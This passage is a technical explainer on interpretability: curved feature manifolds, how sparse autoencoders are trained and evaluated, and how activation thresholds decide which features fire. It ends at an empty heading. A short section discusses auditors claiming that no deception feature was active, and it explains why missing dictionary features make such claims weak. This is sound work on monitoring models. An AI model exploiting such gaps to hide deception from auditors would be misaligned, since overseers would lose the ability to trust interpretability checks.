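*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, examines a quantity with many more values. To predict a line break in text wrapped at a fixed width, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input is a list of tokens, which doesn't include any of these numbers. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that Claude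 3.5 Haiku had adapted to the width by the third line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, something like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A weighted sum of the activations still predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But a curve that rises steadily along one axis while it twists in the others will give a good linear fit, so the high $R^2$ is not evidence that the representation is a straight line.

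Models represent character counts along a curve instead of a straight line partly because a curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while keeping all the vectors similar in length. On a straight line with steps large enough to distinguish 41 characters from 42, the vector for 150 would have to be very long. Transformers also rescale their activations between layers, which squeezes distant points on a line together.

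The second reason is computational. An attention head compares two vectors by a dot product after a linear transformation of each. If the count and the line width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them. A line 30 characters into a width of 60 would then give the same result, 1,800, as one 40 characters into a width of 45, although the first has 30 characters left and the second has 5. If they are instead positions on curves, the head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, each with a different offset.

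They also tested how changing the curve affected the model's output. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Within those six dimensions, replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a later paper, suggests that the neat curve holds only over part of the range. In the base model it examines, an idealised helix fits counts from 20 to 300 badly, with an $R^2$ of 0.18, and removing it matters mainly for wide lines. Training a model's activations toward the helix left errors of 7.3 characters in line breaking, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced straight line and 4.6 for ordinary training on the task. The helix seems to be a better target than the line, but the model's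 own solution is probably messier than a helix.

### Covering a curve with features

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through its features. In a dictionary of 10 million, ten features responded to the number of characters in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two or three of the features were active, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. The researchers could closely reconstruct the average activations for all 150 counts from just these ten features, though the reconstructed curve had slight kinks near the features' directions.

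Six features with directions spaced 60 degrees apart can together represent the position of a point on a unit circle. Each feature's activation is the point's projection onto that feature's direction minus 0.5, with negative results set to zero. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so each feature is active only within 60 degrees of its direction. A point at 20 degrees gives an activation of 0.44 for the feature at 0 degrees, 0.27 for the feature at 60 degrees and zero for the other four. Adding the two active directions, weighted by their activations, gives a vector at 22 degrees, close to the original 20. As the point moves from one feature's direction to the next, the first feature's activation falls and the second's rises.

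In this example, the reading of 0.27 means that the point is toward the edge of that feature's stretch, not that something is faintly present or that the model is unsure. The overlap between neighbouring directions is more than unwanted interference, because the two readings together locate the point.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways a dictionary can represent a *manifold* (a curve or surface). It can *capture* the manifold with a small, fixed group of features that are active at every point and change only in strength, or *tile* it with features that each cover one region. Tiling can produce almost separate regions (*shattering*) or a large, redundant set of overlapping features (*dilution*).

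Researchers trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on manifolds for concepts such as temperature, color and years. On average, the number of features needed to rebuild a manifold was well above the number of dimensions it occupied, an effect called dilution. Most of the autoencoders represented years with some features for the decade and others that became active for years ending in a particular digit. Inspecting only one of these features would reveal little about the timeline.

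It can also be hard to tell which features belong together. Engels and colleagues had grouped features by the angles between their directions. When Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping the features for colors, days and temperature, the angles failed to separate the three concepts. Grouping features by statistics about which ones are active together or exclude each other worked much better. This method also revealed a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the statistics.

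### The weak and strong hypotheses

How much these cases matter depends on whether one holds the strong hypothesis, that all features are directions, or the weak one, that some are. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, emphasized this distinction in 2024, and Barez and colleagues follow him. If the strong hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the model.

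There is good evidence for the weak hypothesis, including linear probes that work for many concepts and models, and edits along single directions that change behavior as expected. But more examples of this kind add little support for the strong hypothesis, because researchers found them by looking for directions. Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. They cite circular features and work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly.

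Smith argues that the weak hypothesis may be enough for finding an example of something worrying inside a model, but that listing every feature and certifying that none is dangerous requires the strong hypothesis to be true. The strong hypothesis could fail even in a model with no curves. A chess program that chooses a move after a long search may contain no variable that represents its reason, because the reason is spread over the whole search. It is unclear whether language models do anything similar, but there is no guarantee that everything a model can do has a corresponding direction.

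Smith also argues against the assumption that every represented variable has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. Both the strong hypothesis and superposition could be true even if this assumption is false. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which has a clear role but doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A model might have directions like that, and nobody would work out their meaning from a list of texts on which they are active. A feature's role may also vary with context. In small language models, Smith saw features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one type of sentence, although the examples that activated them most strongly across a large dataset made them look more specific.

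The best reply to the geometric counterexamples is a modest change to the sum. Engels and colleagues replace each term $f_i d_i$ with $V_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is now a short list of numbers and the columns of $V_i$ span a small subspace. A circle needs two columns, the character count needs about six, and an ordinary feature needs one. The activation vector is still a sum of a few terms, and linear probes can still read each term. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in this sense. But this change gives up the idea that each *direction* has its own meaning, since neither of the two directions used to describe a circle stands for anything a person would name.

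The repair doesn't answer Smith's objection about meaning, and the line-length study gives some support to both sides. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but they couldn't tell the features apart by reading the texts that activated them. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on synthetic text with known line lengths. Yet they had made almost no progress when they started the project with probes and interventions instead of features. They had fitted straight lines to the counts, and they had not expected the model to store the line width only on the line-break tokens. The features helped them find where to look, although no single feature was what they were looking for.

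## How sparse autoencoders find the directions

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from activation vectors alone, without a list of concepts to look for or any information about the text. It has one hidden layer, and researchers train it separately from the language model. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number is the activation of one learned feature.

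### The training loop

Bricken and colleagues first collected the vectors by running their one-layer model on 40 million passages and keeping the MLP activations for 250 tokens from each. This gave them 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers each, of which they used about 8 billion. They shuffled the vectors so that every training batch mixed many texts.

Training then repeats the same few operations on one batch after another. The encoder subtracts a constant vector $b_d$ from the activation vector $x$, takes the dot product with each feature's encoder direction, and adds a bias for that feature:

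$$z = W_e(x - b_d) + b_e .$$

An activation function $\sigma$ turns these pre-activations into activations, $f = \sigma(z)$, and sets most of them to zero. (The 2023 study used a ReLU, and most later work uses JumpReLU or TopK. The next section explains how they differ.) The decoder then computes the reconstruction, $\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$, which is the sum from the definition of a feature. Finally, the training program compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$ and adjusts all the weights and biases slightly to lower a loss. The version with an L1 penalty is

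$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| ,$$

and the version with an L0 penalty is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of non-zero } f_i).$$

$\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes using features. In the earlier three-dimensional example, two features with strengths 5 and 2 rebuilt the vector (4.1, 3.9, 2) as (4, 4, 2). The squared error is 0.02, the L1 sum is 7 and the L0 count is 2. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, the L1 loss is 0.09 and the L0 loss is 0.04.

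The L1 penalty makes the strengths too small. Suppose $x - b_d$ is exactly 5 times one decoder direction. With an L1 penalty, the loss at strength $f$ is $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 1$, the best strength is 4.5, although the true one is 5. The L0 penalty is the same for any non-zero strength, so the best strength is exactly 5. But a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the number of non-zero strengths unchanged, so the L0 penalty gives training no slope to follow. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimated slope instead.

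Both studies also keep every decoder direction at length 1. Without this rule, training could double the length of every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### Nothing in the loss refers to meaning

The first term of the loss compares the model's activation vector with its reconstruction, and the second adds up or counts feature activations. Neither term uses the text that the vector came from. The reason to expect meaningful directions is the hypothesis that the model builds its activations from a few of them at a time. If it does, a dictionary of those directions should reconstruct the activations accurately with a small sparsity penalty.

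However, a different set of directions may give the same reconstruction with a lower penalty, as with the French-medicine direction earlier. If two features at right angles always occur together, each at strength 1, keeping them separate gives a penalty of 2 under either L1 or L0 (before multiplying by $\lambda$). A single merged direction of strength 1.41 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41 under L1 and 1 under L0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that, without further assumptions, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always occur together.

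Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of their transformer's weight matrices, which erased what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. Many of the autoencoder's features each responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", but the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. A low loss is therefore no evidence that features are interpretable, and researchers have to test for that separately.

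### Two meanings of "sparse"

L0 is the number of features active on a token. A feature's density is the share of tokens on which it is active. Both are supposed to be low, but the usual loss controls only L0.

A dictionary's average L0 is the sum of its features' densities. A dictionary with 65,536 features and an average L0 of 50 therefore has an average density of 0.076%, or about one token in 1,300. But individual features can be far from that average. Forty features could be active on every token while the other 65,496 averaged ten active per token between them, and the average L0 would still be 50. L0 can also be high when every feature is rarely active. If a million features were each active on only 0.1% of tokens, the average L0 would be 1,000.

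A feature that stands for something specific, like Arabic script, should be active on only a small share of tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) added a second penalty, on features that are active too often, and an aggressive version of it eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. That limit is still loose, since Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used.

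L0, the number of active features, is largely the researchers' choice. McDougall and colleagues penalise the squared difference between L0 and a target, and they release dictionaries with targets from 10 to 150. The same activation vector may therefore have around ten active features in one dictionary and well over a hundred in another, so L0 doesn't measure how many things the model is representing.

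### Dictionary size and dead features

Researchers also choose the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and the larger dictionaries kept revealing rarer features, with no sign of a limit.

Rare concepts are hard to learn because a feature for one reduces the reconstruction error on very few vectors. A concept that occurs on one token in ten million appears in only about 800 of 8 billion vectors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports an earlier finding by Templeton and colleagues that how often a city, food or chemical element occurs predicts whether it gets a feature.

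Some features in a dictionary become *dead*, meaning that they stop being active on any input. With a ReLU, a dead feature receives no updates from the reconstruction error, so it usually stays dead. At four points in training, Bricken and colleagues looked for features that had been inactive for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors. They gave each one a new direction, copied from an activation vector that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. They also made its new encoder vector short, so that the feature would respond only weakly at first and not disturb the others.

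Some features are almost never active. In several of the 2023 dictionaries, a cluster of features was active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of these were interpretable, and the cluster seemed to be an artefact of training. Neel Nanda, who replicated the study on another one-layer model, found no dead features, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. He couldn't work out what the direction meant.

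A dictionary's stated size is therefore an upper limit on its number of useful features. Dead features have become less of a problem since 2023. Alibaba's Qwen team trained the *Qwen-Scope* (2026) dictionaries with an extra loss term to keep features alive, and almost all of these dictionaries have a negligible number of dead features.

### Current dictionaries

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total, though many probably overlap. They trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% of the computation needed to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space.

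Google DeepMind (2025) released a successor that December. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have 16,000 to 256,000 features each, with about a million at some layers. *Qwen-Scope* covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer, and keeps exactly 50 or 100 of them for each token. The 36 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model have more than two million features in total, whether 50 or 100 are kept. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds dictionaries for chat versions of Qwen3, with a target L0 of 80 or 160.

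### What the reconstruction misses

Researchers can test how much a dictionary captures by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. Bricken and colleagues compared the resulting loss on next-token prediction with the loss when they set all the MLP activations to zero. For example, if the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 4.0 with the activations set to zero, and is 3.21 with the reconstructions, the dictionary recovers 79% of the loss reduction that the layer provides. Their main dictionary, which has 4,096 features, recovered 79%, and their largest, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

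These percentages are inflated because they are measured against an easy baseline, a model whose only MLP layer outputs nothing useful. Bricken and colleagues themselves regard the results as overestimates. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a new transformer with a much smaller MLP block. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the one before.

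A second measure, the *fraction of variance unexplained*, uses only the activations. It is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 22.6% for one Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 features at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 38 active features. For another dictionary of the same size, with 76 active features, the figure is still 18.6%.

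The 22.6% is a ratio of squared lengths, so the typical error vector is √0.226, or about 0.48, times as long as the typical difference between an activation vector and the average. If the 38 active features contributed equally and at right angles to each other, each would account for about 2% of the variance, and the error would account for as much as eleven more such features.

The two measures don't always improve together. In experiments by He and colleagues, raising L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained but generally improved the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found that errors in the residual stream reduced predictive accuracy more than errors in the output of a single block, probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

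Engels and colleagues investigated what the reconstruction error contains. When a feature is missing from the dictionary, its whole contribution ends up in the error. A linear map may be able to recover that contribution by projecting the activation vector onto a suitable direction and scaling the feature's direction by the result. Missing features should therefore make the error partly predictable. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, a linear map predicted about half of the error's variance, from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The error's size alone was even more predictable. Small and larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

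The rest of the error, which the linear map couldn't predict, may be a different kind of problem. In the middle layers, it stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew, provided L0 was the same. If this trend continues, a larger dictionary will not remove it. When the researchers trained new autoencoders on each part of the error, the unpredictable part gave a worse reconstruction and less interpretable features. It also worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. The cause is still unknown. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that approximating a curve more closely may only take more features, so the curved representations described earlier don't by themselves imply an error that never goes away.

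### Claims that no feature was active

Suppose an auditor reports that no feature for deception was active while a model wrote an answer. That finding applies only to one dictionary at one layer. The dictionary may have no feature for deception, in which case the report would be the same whether or not the model was representing deception. McDougall and colleagues state that narrower autoencoders completely miss some features that wider ones capture, and they list how much is missing and how much it matters as an open problem.

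The gaps are likely to be worse for specialised subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope dictionaries with ones trained specifically on clinical text. On that text, the general dictionaries left larger errors, and more of the error was linearly predictable, so they probably lacked clinical features that an autoencoder of the same kind could have learned. For *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team excluded activation vectors of extreme length from training. These vectors occur mostly at the first token of a text, so an inactive feature there is weak evidence that what it represents is absent.

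In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) test whether the reconstruction error contains something important. They replace each activation vector with the average vector plus the error, which removes everything specific that the dictionary captured. If the model can still do the task, the information it needs is in the error. An auditor who wants to claim that something is absent should run a test like this, because a list of active features doesn't include what the dictionary left out.

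### Directions from labelled examples

If researchers know the concept in advance, they can find a direction for it more directly, without searching through thousands of features for one that matches. They collect examples with and without the concept. Then they either train a linear probe to separate the two groups and use its weights as the direction, or average the activation vectors in each group and subtract one average from the other.

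However, like the gender probe that picks up some Frenchness, such a direction can include anything that tends to accompany the concept. Suppose 90% of the Arabic examples are news articles, but only 10% of the others are. If the model adds a vector $a$ for Arabic and a vector $n$ for news, the two averages differ by $a + 0.8n$. Using this direction to detect Arabic would also pick up English news. A probe can learn to ignore the news component if the examples include enough Arabic text that isn't news, but they may not. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), which studies automatic scoring of language learners' speech, tries to reduce this problem by training the classifier on the activations of a sparse autoencoder and then converting the result back into a direction.

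Makelov and colleagues build a whole dictionary of directions from labels. The model's task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". They describe each sentence by three attributes: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximate a sentence's activation vector by adding the directions for its three attributes to the overall average.

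A supervised dictionary has a useful safeguard, because the vectors for an attribute's values shrink to zero as the amount of data grows if the attribute is not linearly detectable in the activations. The dictionary is also a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 Small, researchers could edit the attributes about as effectively with some autoencoders trained on sentences from this task as with the supervised dictionary.

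But researchers have to know the right attributes first. Makelov and colleagues took theirs from earlier research on how GPT-2 does this task, and the alternatives they tried were no more successful. Nobody has a list of the attributes for everything a language model represents. *Position* (2025) therefore argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts that researchers don't yet know about.

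In the supervised dictionary, the labels also determine when a feature is active. Its direction has strength 1 if the sentence has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. With a sparse autoencoder, we can judge whether a feature is active only from the size of its activation.

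## How a threshold decides that a feature is active

The last step in a sparse autoencoder's encoder is the activation function, which turns each feature's pre-activation into an activation. For feature $i$, with encoder direction $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, the pre-activation is

$$z_i = w_i^{T}(x-b_d) + b_i .$$

The feature is active on the token if its activation is above zero. The activation function therefore determines both whether the feature is active and how large its activation is. Much of the work on autoencoders since 2023 has gone into separating the two, because a setting that works well for one can make the other worse.

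### Silencing a false alarm

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and $b_d$ is zero. Feature 1 has the decoder direction $d_1$ = (1, 0) and feature 2 has $d_2$ = (0.6, 0.8). For now, the encoder uses the same two directions and has no bias. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 2, the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6). The reading for feature 2 is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, which matches its strength. The reading for feature 1 is 1.2, although feature 1 is absent.

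The simplest activation function is the ReLU,

$$f_i = \max(0, z_i),$$

which removes negative interference but lets the 1.2 through. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe this as the general problem with ReLU autoencoders. A feature's pre-activation is high when the feature is present, but it isn't always negative when the feature is absent.

One remedy is a negative bias. With a bias of −1.5 on both features, the pre-activation for feature 1 drops to −0.3 and the ReLU sets it to zero. But the activation of feature 2 also falls, from 2 to 0.5. This is *shrinkage*, and it adds to the shrinkage an L1 penalty causes. Rescaling doesn't fix it. Multiplying by 4 would bring 0.5 back to 2, but a true strength of 3 would become (3 − 1.5) × 4 = 6.

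The *JumpReLU* adds a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With no bias and a threshold of 1.5, feature 1 is silent and feature 2 keeps its full strength of 2.

A *gated* autoencoder, an earlier design, computes two pre-activations for each feature, one for each job:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i^{\text{mag}}) & \text{if } z_i^{\text{gate}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

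If a gated autoencoder computes a feature's gate and magnitude from different encoder directions, the feature can have a large magnitude and still be inactive because its gate is closed. In practice the two usually share a direction, and the gate is then a threshold on the projection onto that direction. For example, with a gate bias of −1.5 and a magnitude bias of 0, the gate opens exactly when the projection exceeds 1.5. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a gated autoencoder with shared encoder weights is equivalent to one with a JumpReLU activation.

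Under all three functions, whether a feature is active depends only on its own pre-activation. Other features on the same token affect the result only by adding interference to that pre-activation.

A threshold can miss a feature that is present. If feature 1 is present alone at strength 1.3, its pre-activation is 1.3, and both the bias of −1.5 and the threshold of 1.5 set its activation to zero. A threshold of 1.25 would handle both tokens correctly. But when feature 1 is absent, feature 2 at strength 2.2 gives it a pre-activation of 1.32, which is higher than the 1.3 from feature 1 itself, so no threshold on the pre-activation can be right in every case.

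Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared these designs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries with 131,000 features. At the same L0, the JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than the gated ones, and at least as well as the TopK autoencoders described below. Randomly chosen features from all three kinds were about equally interpretable. However, the JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more features active on over 10% of tokens than the gated dictionaries did. These features tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary (fewer than 80 features).

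### Competition between features

*TopK* autoencoders replace the threshold with a quota:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest on this token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When only the $K$ highest pre-activations on each token are kept, whether a feature is active depends on the other features' pre-activations. A pre-activation of 1.3 may be enough on one token but too low on another, where $K$ other features have higher ones. This rule lets researchers set L0, the number of active features per token, exactly and train without a sparsity penalty.

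Suppose both features are present on a third token, feature 1 at 1.3 and feature 2 at 2. The activation vector is (2.5, 1.6), and the readings are 2.5 and 2.78. With $K$ = 1, TopK keeps only feature 2. The table gives the activations of features 1 and 2, in that order, for all three tokens.

| | Feature 2 alone | Feature 1 alone | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths | 0 and 2 | 1.3 and 0 | 1.3 and 2 |
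| ReLU | 1.2 and 2 | 1.3 and 0.78 | 2.5 and 2.78 |
| ReLU, bias −1.5 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1.28 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.5 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.78 |
| TopK, $K$ = 1 | 0 and 2 | 1.3 and 0 | 0 and 2.78 |

TopK is right on the first two tokens, where the number of features present happens to equal $K$. On the third token, JumpReLU finds the right two features but gives both too high a value, because each reading includes a leak from the other.

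Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoftSAE* that a simple conjunction should need few features and a specialised technical term many. A fixed $K$ fills the conjunction's unused places with noise and drops real features from the technical term. SoftSAE adds a small network that predicts a suitable $K$ for each token. During training, SoftSAE gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 instead of either selecting it or not, and the weights add up to the predicted $K$. The autoencoder can still pass information through features with tiny but non-zero weights, so Stępień and colleagues switch to an ordinary TopK in the last phase of training.

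*BatchTopK* keeps the $K \times B$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens get more than $K$ features and others fewer. If the three tokens in the table formed a batch with $K$ = 1, it would keep 2.78, 2.5 and 2. The third token would get both of its features, but the second would get none, because its pre-activation of 1.3 is smaller than those three.

This rule would be awkward outside training, since the features active on a token would depend on which other texts a researcher happened to process alongside it. BatchTopK therefore switches to a fixed threshold afterwards:

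$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\theta$ comes from a moving average of activation statistics kept during training. Once it is fixed, whether a feature is active depends only on that feature's own activation, as with a JumpReLU, except that all features share one threshold. A shared threshold can be a poor fit for a feature that is typically much weaker than the others. Stępień and colleagues also object that the number of features above a common threshold is a poor guide to a token's complexity, because several high activations may be redundant. The same objection applies to separate thresholds.

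All these rules discard negative readings. Hu and colleagues, who consider it arbitrary which end of a direction counts as positive, use two thresholds instead. Their *BiJumpReLU* keeps a pre-activation if it is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. On Wikipedia text, BiJumpReLU explained an average of 97.3% of the variance across six layers of Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94.9% for a JumpReLU. We would expect some advantage, because a two-sided feature can replace two one-sided features that point in opposite directions.

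### A separate direction for reading

In the two-direction example, the trouble starts before the threshold, when the encoder reads feature 1 along $d_1$. A better encoder direction is $w_1$ = (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to $d_2$. When feature 2 is present alone at strength 2, the new reading for feature 1 is 1.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 0. When feature 1 is present alone at 1.3, the reading is 1.3. The matching direction for feature 2 is (0, 1.25), and on the third token the two readings are exactly 1.3 and 2. An ordinary ReLU with no bias is then correct on all three tokens. (TopK with $K$ = 1 would still drop feature 1 from the third token, because a better reading doesn't create a second place.)

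This correction works because the layer has as many dimensions as features. Suppose the layer also has a third feature, with direction $d_3$ = (0, 1). An exact encoder direction for feature 3 would have to be at right angles to both $d_1$ and $d_2$, but the only such vector in a plane is (0, 0), which always gives a reading of 0. The corrected directions for features 1 and 2 now also respond to feature 3. When only feature 3 is present, at strength 1, the direction (0, 1.25) gives feature 2 a reading of 1.25, and the direction (1, −0.75) gives feature 1 a reading of −0.75. A ReLU removes the negative reading, but if feature 1 is also present, at strength 1.3, its reading is 0.55 instead of 1.3.

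The same is true in any number of dimensions. Let the columns of a matrix $D$ be the $M$ decoder directions in an $n$-dimensional space, and let the rows of $W$ be the encoder directions. Exact correction for every feature requires

$$WD = I_M ,$$

where $I_M$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product $WD$ has rank at most $n$, since every reading passes through only $n$ numbers. The identity matrix has rank $M$. If $M$ is larger than $n$, the two can't be equal.

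Even the best encoder direction can leave most of the interference from other features in place. Take 65,536 random feature directions in 4,096 dimensions, and suppose every feature is present once at strength 1. If the encoder reads a feature along its own decoder direction, the squares of the leaks from all the other features add up to about 16. The best encoder direction that still reads the feature itself correctly lowers this total only to about 15.

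A trained encoder can do better than this calculation suggests, because features don't all occur equally often or in random combinations. Removing a leak from a strong feature that often appears on the same tokens reduces error much more than removing one from a feature that almost never does. The training loss averages over real tokens, so training favours correcting the leaks that cause the most error. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues started each encoder direction as a copy of the decoder direction, then let training change the two separately.

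### When a feature fires and what it writes

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give another reason for the encoder and decoder directions to differ. In their account, the first determines when a feature fires, and the second determines the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

Their argument starts from the fact that a transformer's activation vectors cluster around a dominant average direction. An encoder direction close to that average, say within 40 degrees, would give a high reading on nearly every token, so the feature could not be sparse. Training therefore pushes encoder directions to nearly 90 degrees from the average. It doesn't push decoder directions this way, because they don't affect when a feature is active. The argument is not quite complete, because a negative bias could subtract a constant reading. It works if the component along the average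 direction varies in size between tokens, because no single bias can then remove it.

The sparsity penalty also affects encoder and decoder directions differently. If two features have the same encoder direction and bias, they are active on the same tokens at the same strength. Training can merge them into one feature that writes $d_i + d_j$, which gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature. The penalty creates no comparable pressure to merge two features with the same *decoder* direction but different encoder directions if they are active on different tokens.

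Zhang and Wang found two features in a TopK dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M whose decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74 but whose encoder directions have a cosine of only 0.21. One feature is active on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In the test data, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. The researchers then added each decoder direction, scaled to the same length, to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither feature was active. Both additions made "aim" more likely as the next token, by similar amounts. Features with similar decoder directions can therefore become active under quite different conditions, though this is a single case, chosen for its similar decoder directions.

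The projection onto a feature's decoder direction therefore doesn't determine whether the feature is active. In the two-direction example, the vector (1.2, 1.6) has a projection of 1.2 onto $d_1$, but the corrected encoder gives feature 1 a reading of exactly zero.

### When a threshold can separate present from absent

A threshold can separate present features from absent ones even when the readings are imperfect, as long as the reading of every present feature is above it and the reading of every absent feature is below it. Hu and colleagues give conditions under which such a threshold exists.

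Suppose at most $K$ features are active on a token, with strengths between $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$, and every pair of directions has a cosine of at most $\epsilon$, ignoring sign. If the encoder reads each feature along its own direction, an absent feature's reading is at most $\epsilon K s_{\max}$, when all the leaks are as large as possible and have the same sign. A present feature receives leaks from at most $K-1$ others, so its reading is at least $s_{\min} - \epsilon(K-1)s_{\max}$. There is room for a threshold between these two values if

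$$s_{\min} > \epsilon\,(2K-1)\,s_{\max} .$$

When all strengths are equal, this becomes the coherence condition for unique decompositions, $\epsilon < 1/(2K-1)$. Unequal strengths make it harder to satisfy. With $K = 5$ and a largest cosine of 0.1, it requires the weakest active feature to be more than 90% as strong as the strongest. Like the coherence condition, this is a worst-case condition, but it shows that weak features that occur alongside strong ones are at greatest risk of being missed.

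According to the theorem by Hu and colleagues, the readings above the threshold also rebuild the activation vector exactly. This fails when there are more directions than dimensions. For example, with three unit vectors in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the theorem's encoder gives the first feature a reading of 0.67 when it is present alone at strength 1. A threshold can still select the right feature, but its strength is wrong and the reconstruction is a third too short.

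O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove a general limit of this kind in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). When there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no encoder that consists of one linear step and a nonlinearity can recover every sparse combination exactly. In the case of a JumpReLU, this is because it returns the pre-activation unchanged above its threshold. If features 1 and 2 are both active, a change in the strength of feature 2 therefore also changes the activation of feature 1, unless $w_1$ is at right angles to $d_2$. Exact recovery would require $w_1$ to be at right angles to the direction of every other feature that can be active alongside feature 1, and the previous argument shows that the encoder can't meet this condition for every feature.

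Hu and colleagues reply that the missing threshold is at fault, not the linear step. This is a fair reply about identifying which features are active, at least when their conditions hold, but a threshold makes no difference to estimating how strong those features are.

The alternative to an encoder is to search for the best sparse combination of decoder directions separately for each activation vector. This search takes an iterative calculation for every token, while an encoder needs a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the autoencoder as a fast approximation to the search. The difference in quality between the encoder and the search is called the *amortisation gap*.

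It is less clear how much of the practical trouble comes from the encoder. In the synthetic experiments of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), autoencoders recovered the true features much less accurately than per-vector search did, even in settings where theory guarantees that a search can succeed. But replacing only an autoencoder's encoder with a search, while keeping its decoder directions, left most of the gap, because the autoencoder had learned worse directions. An inaccurate encoder may still be partly responsible, since the decoder learns its directions from the activations the encoder produces.

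### Training a threshold

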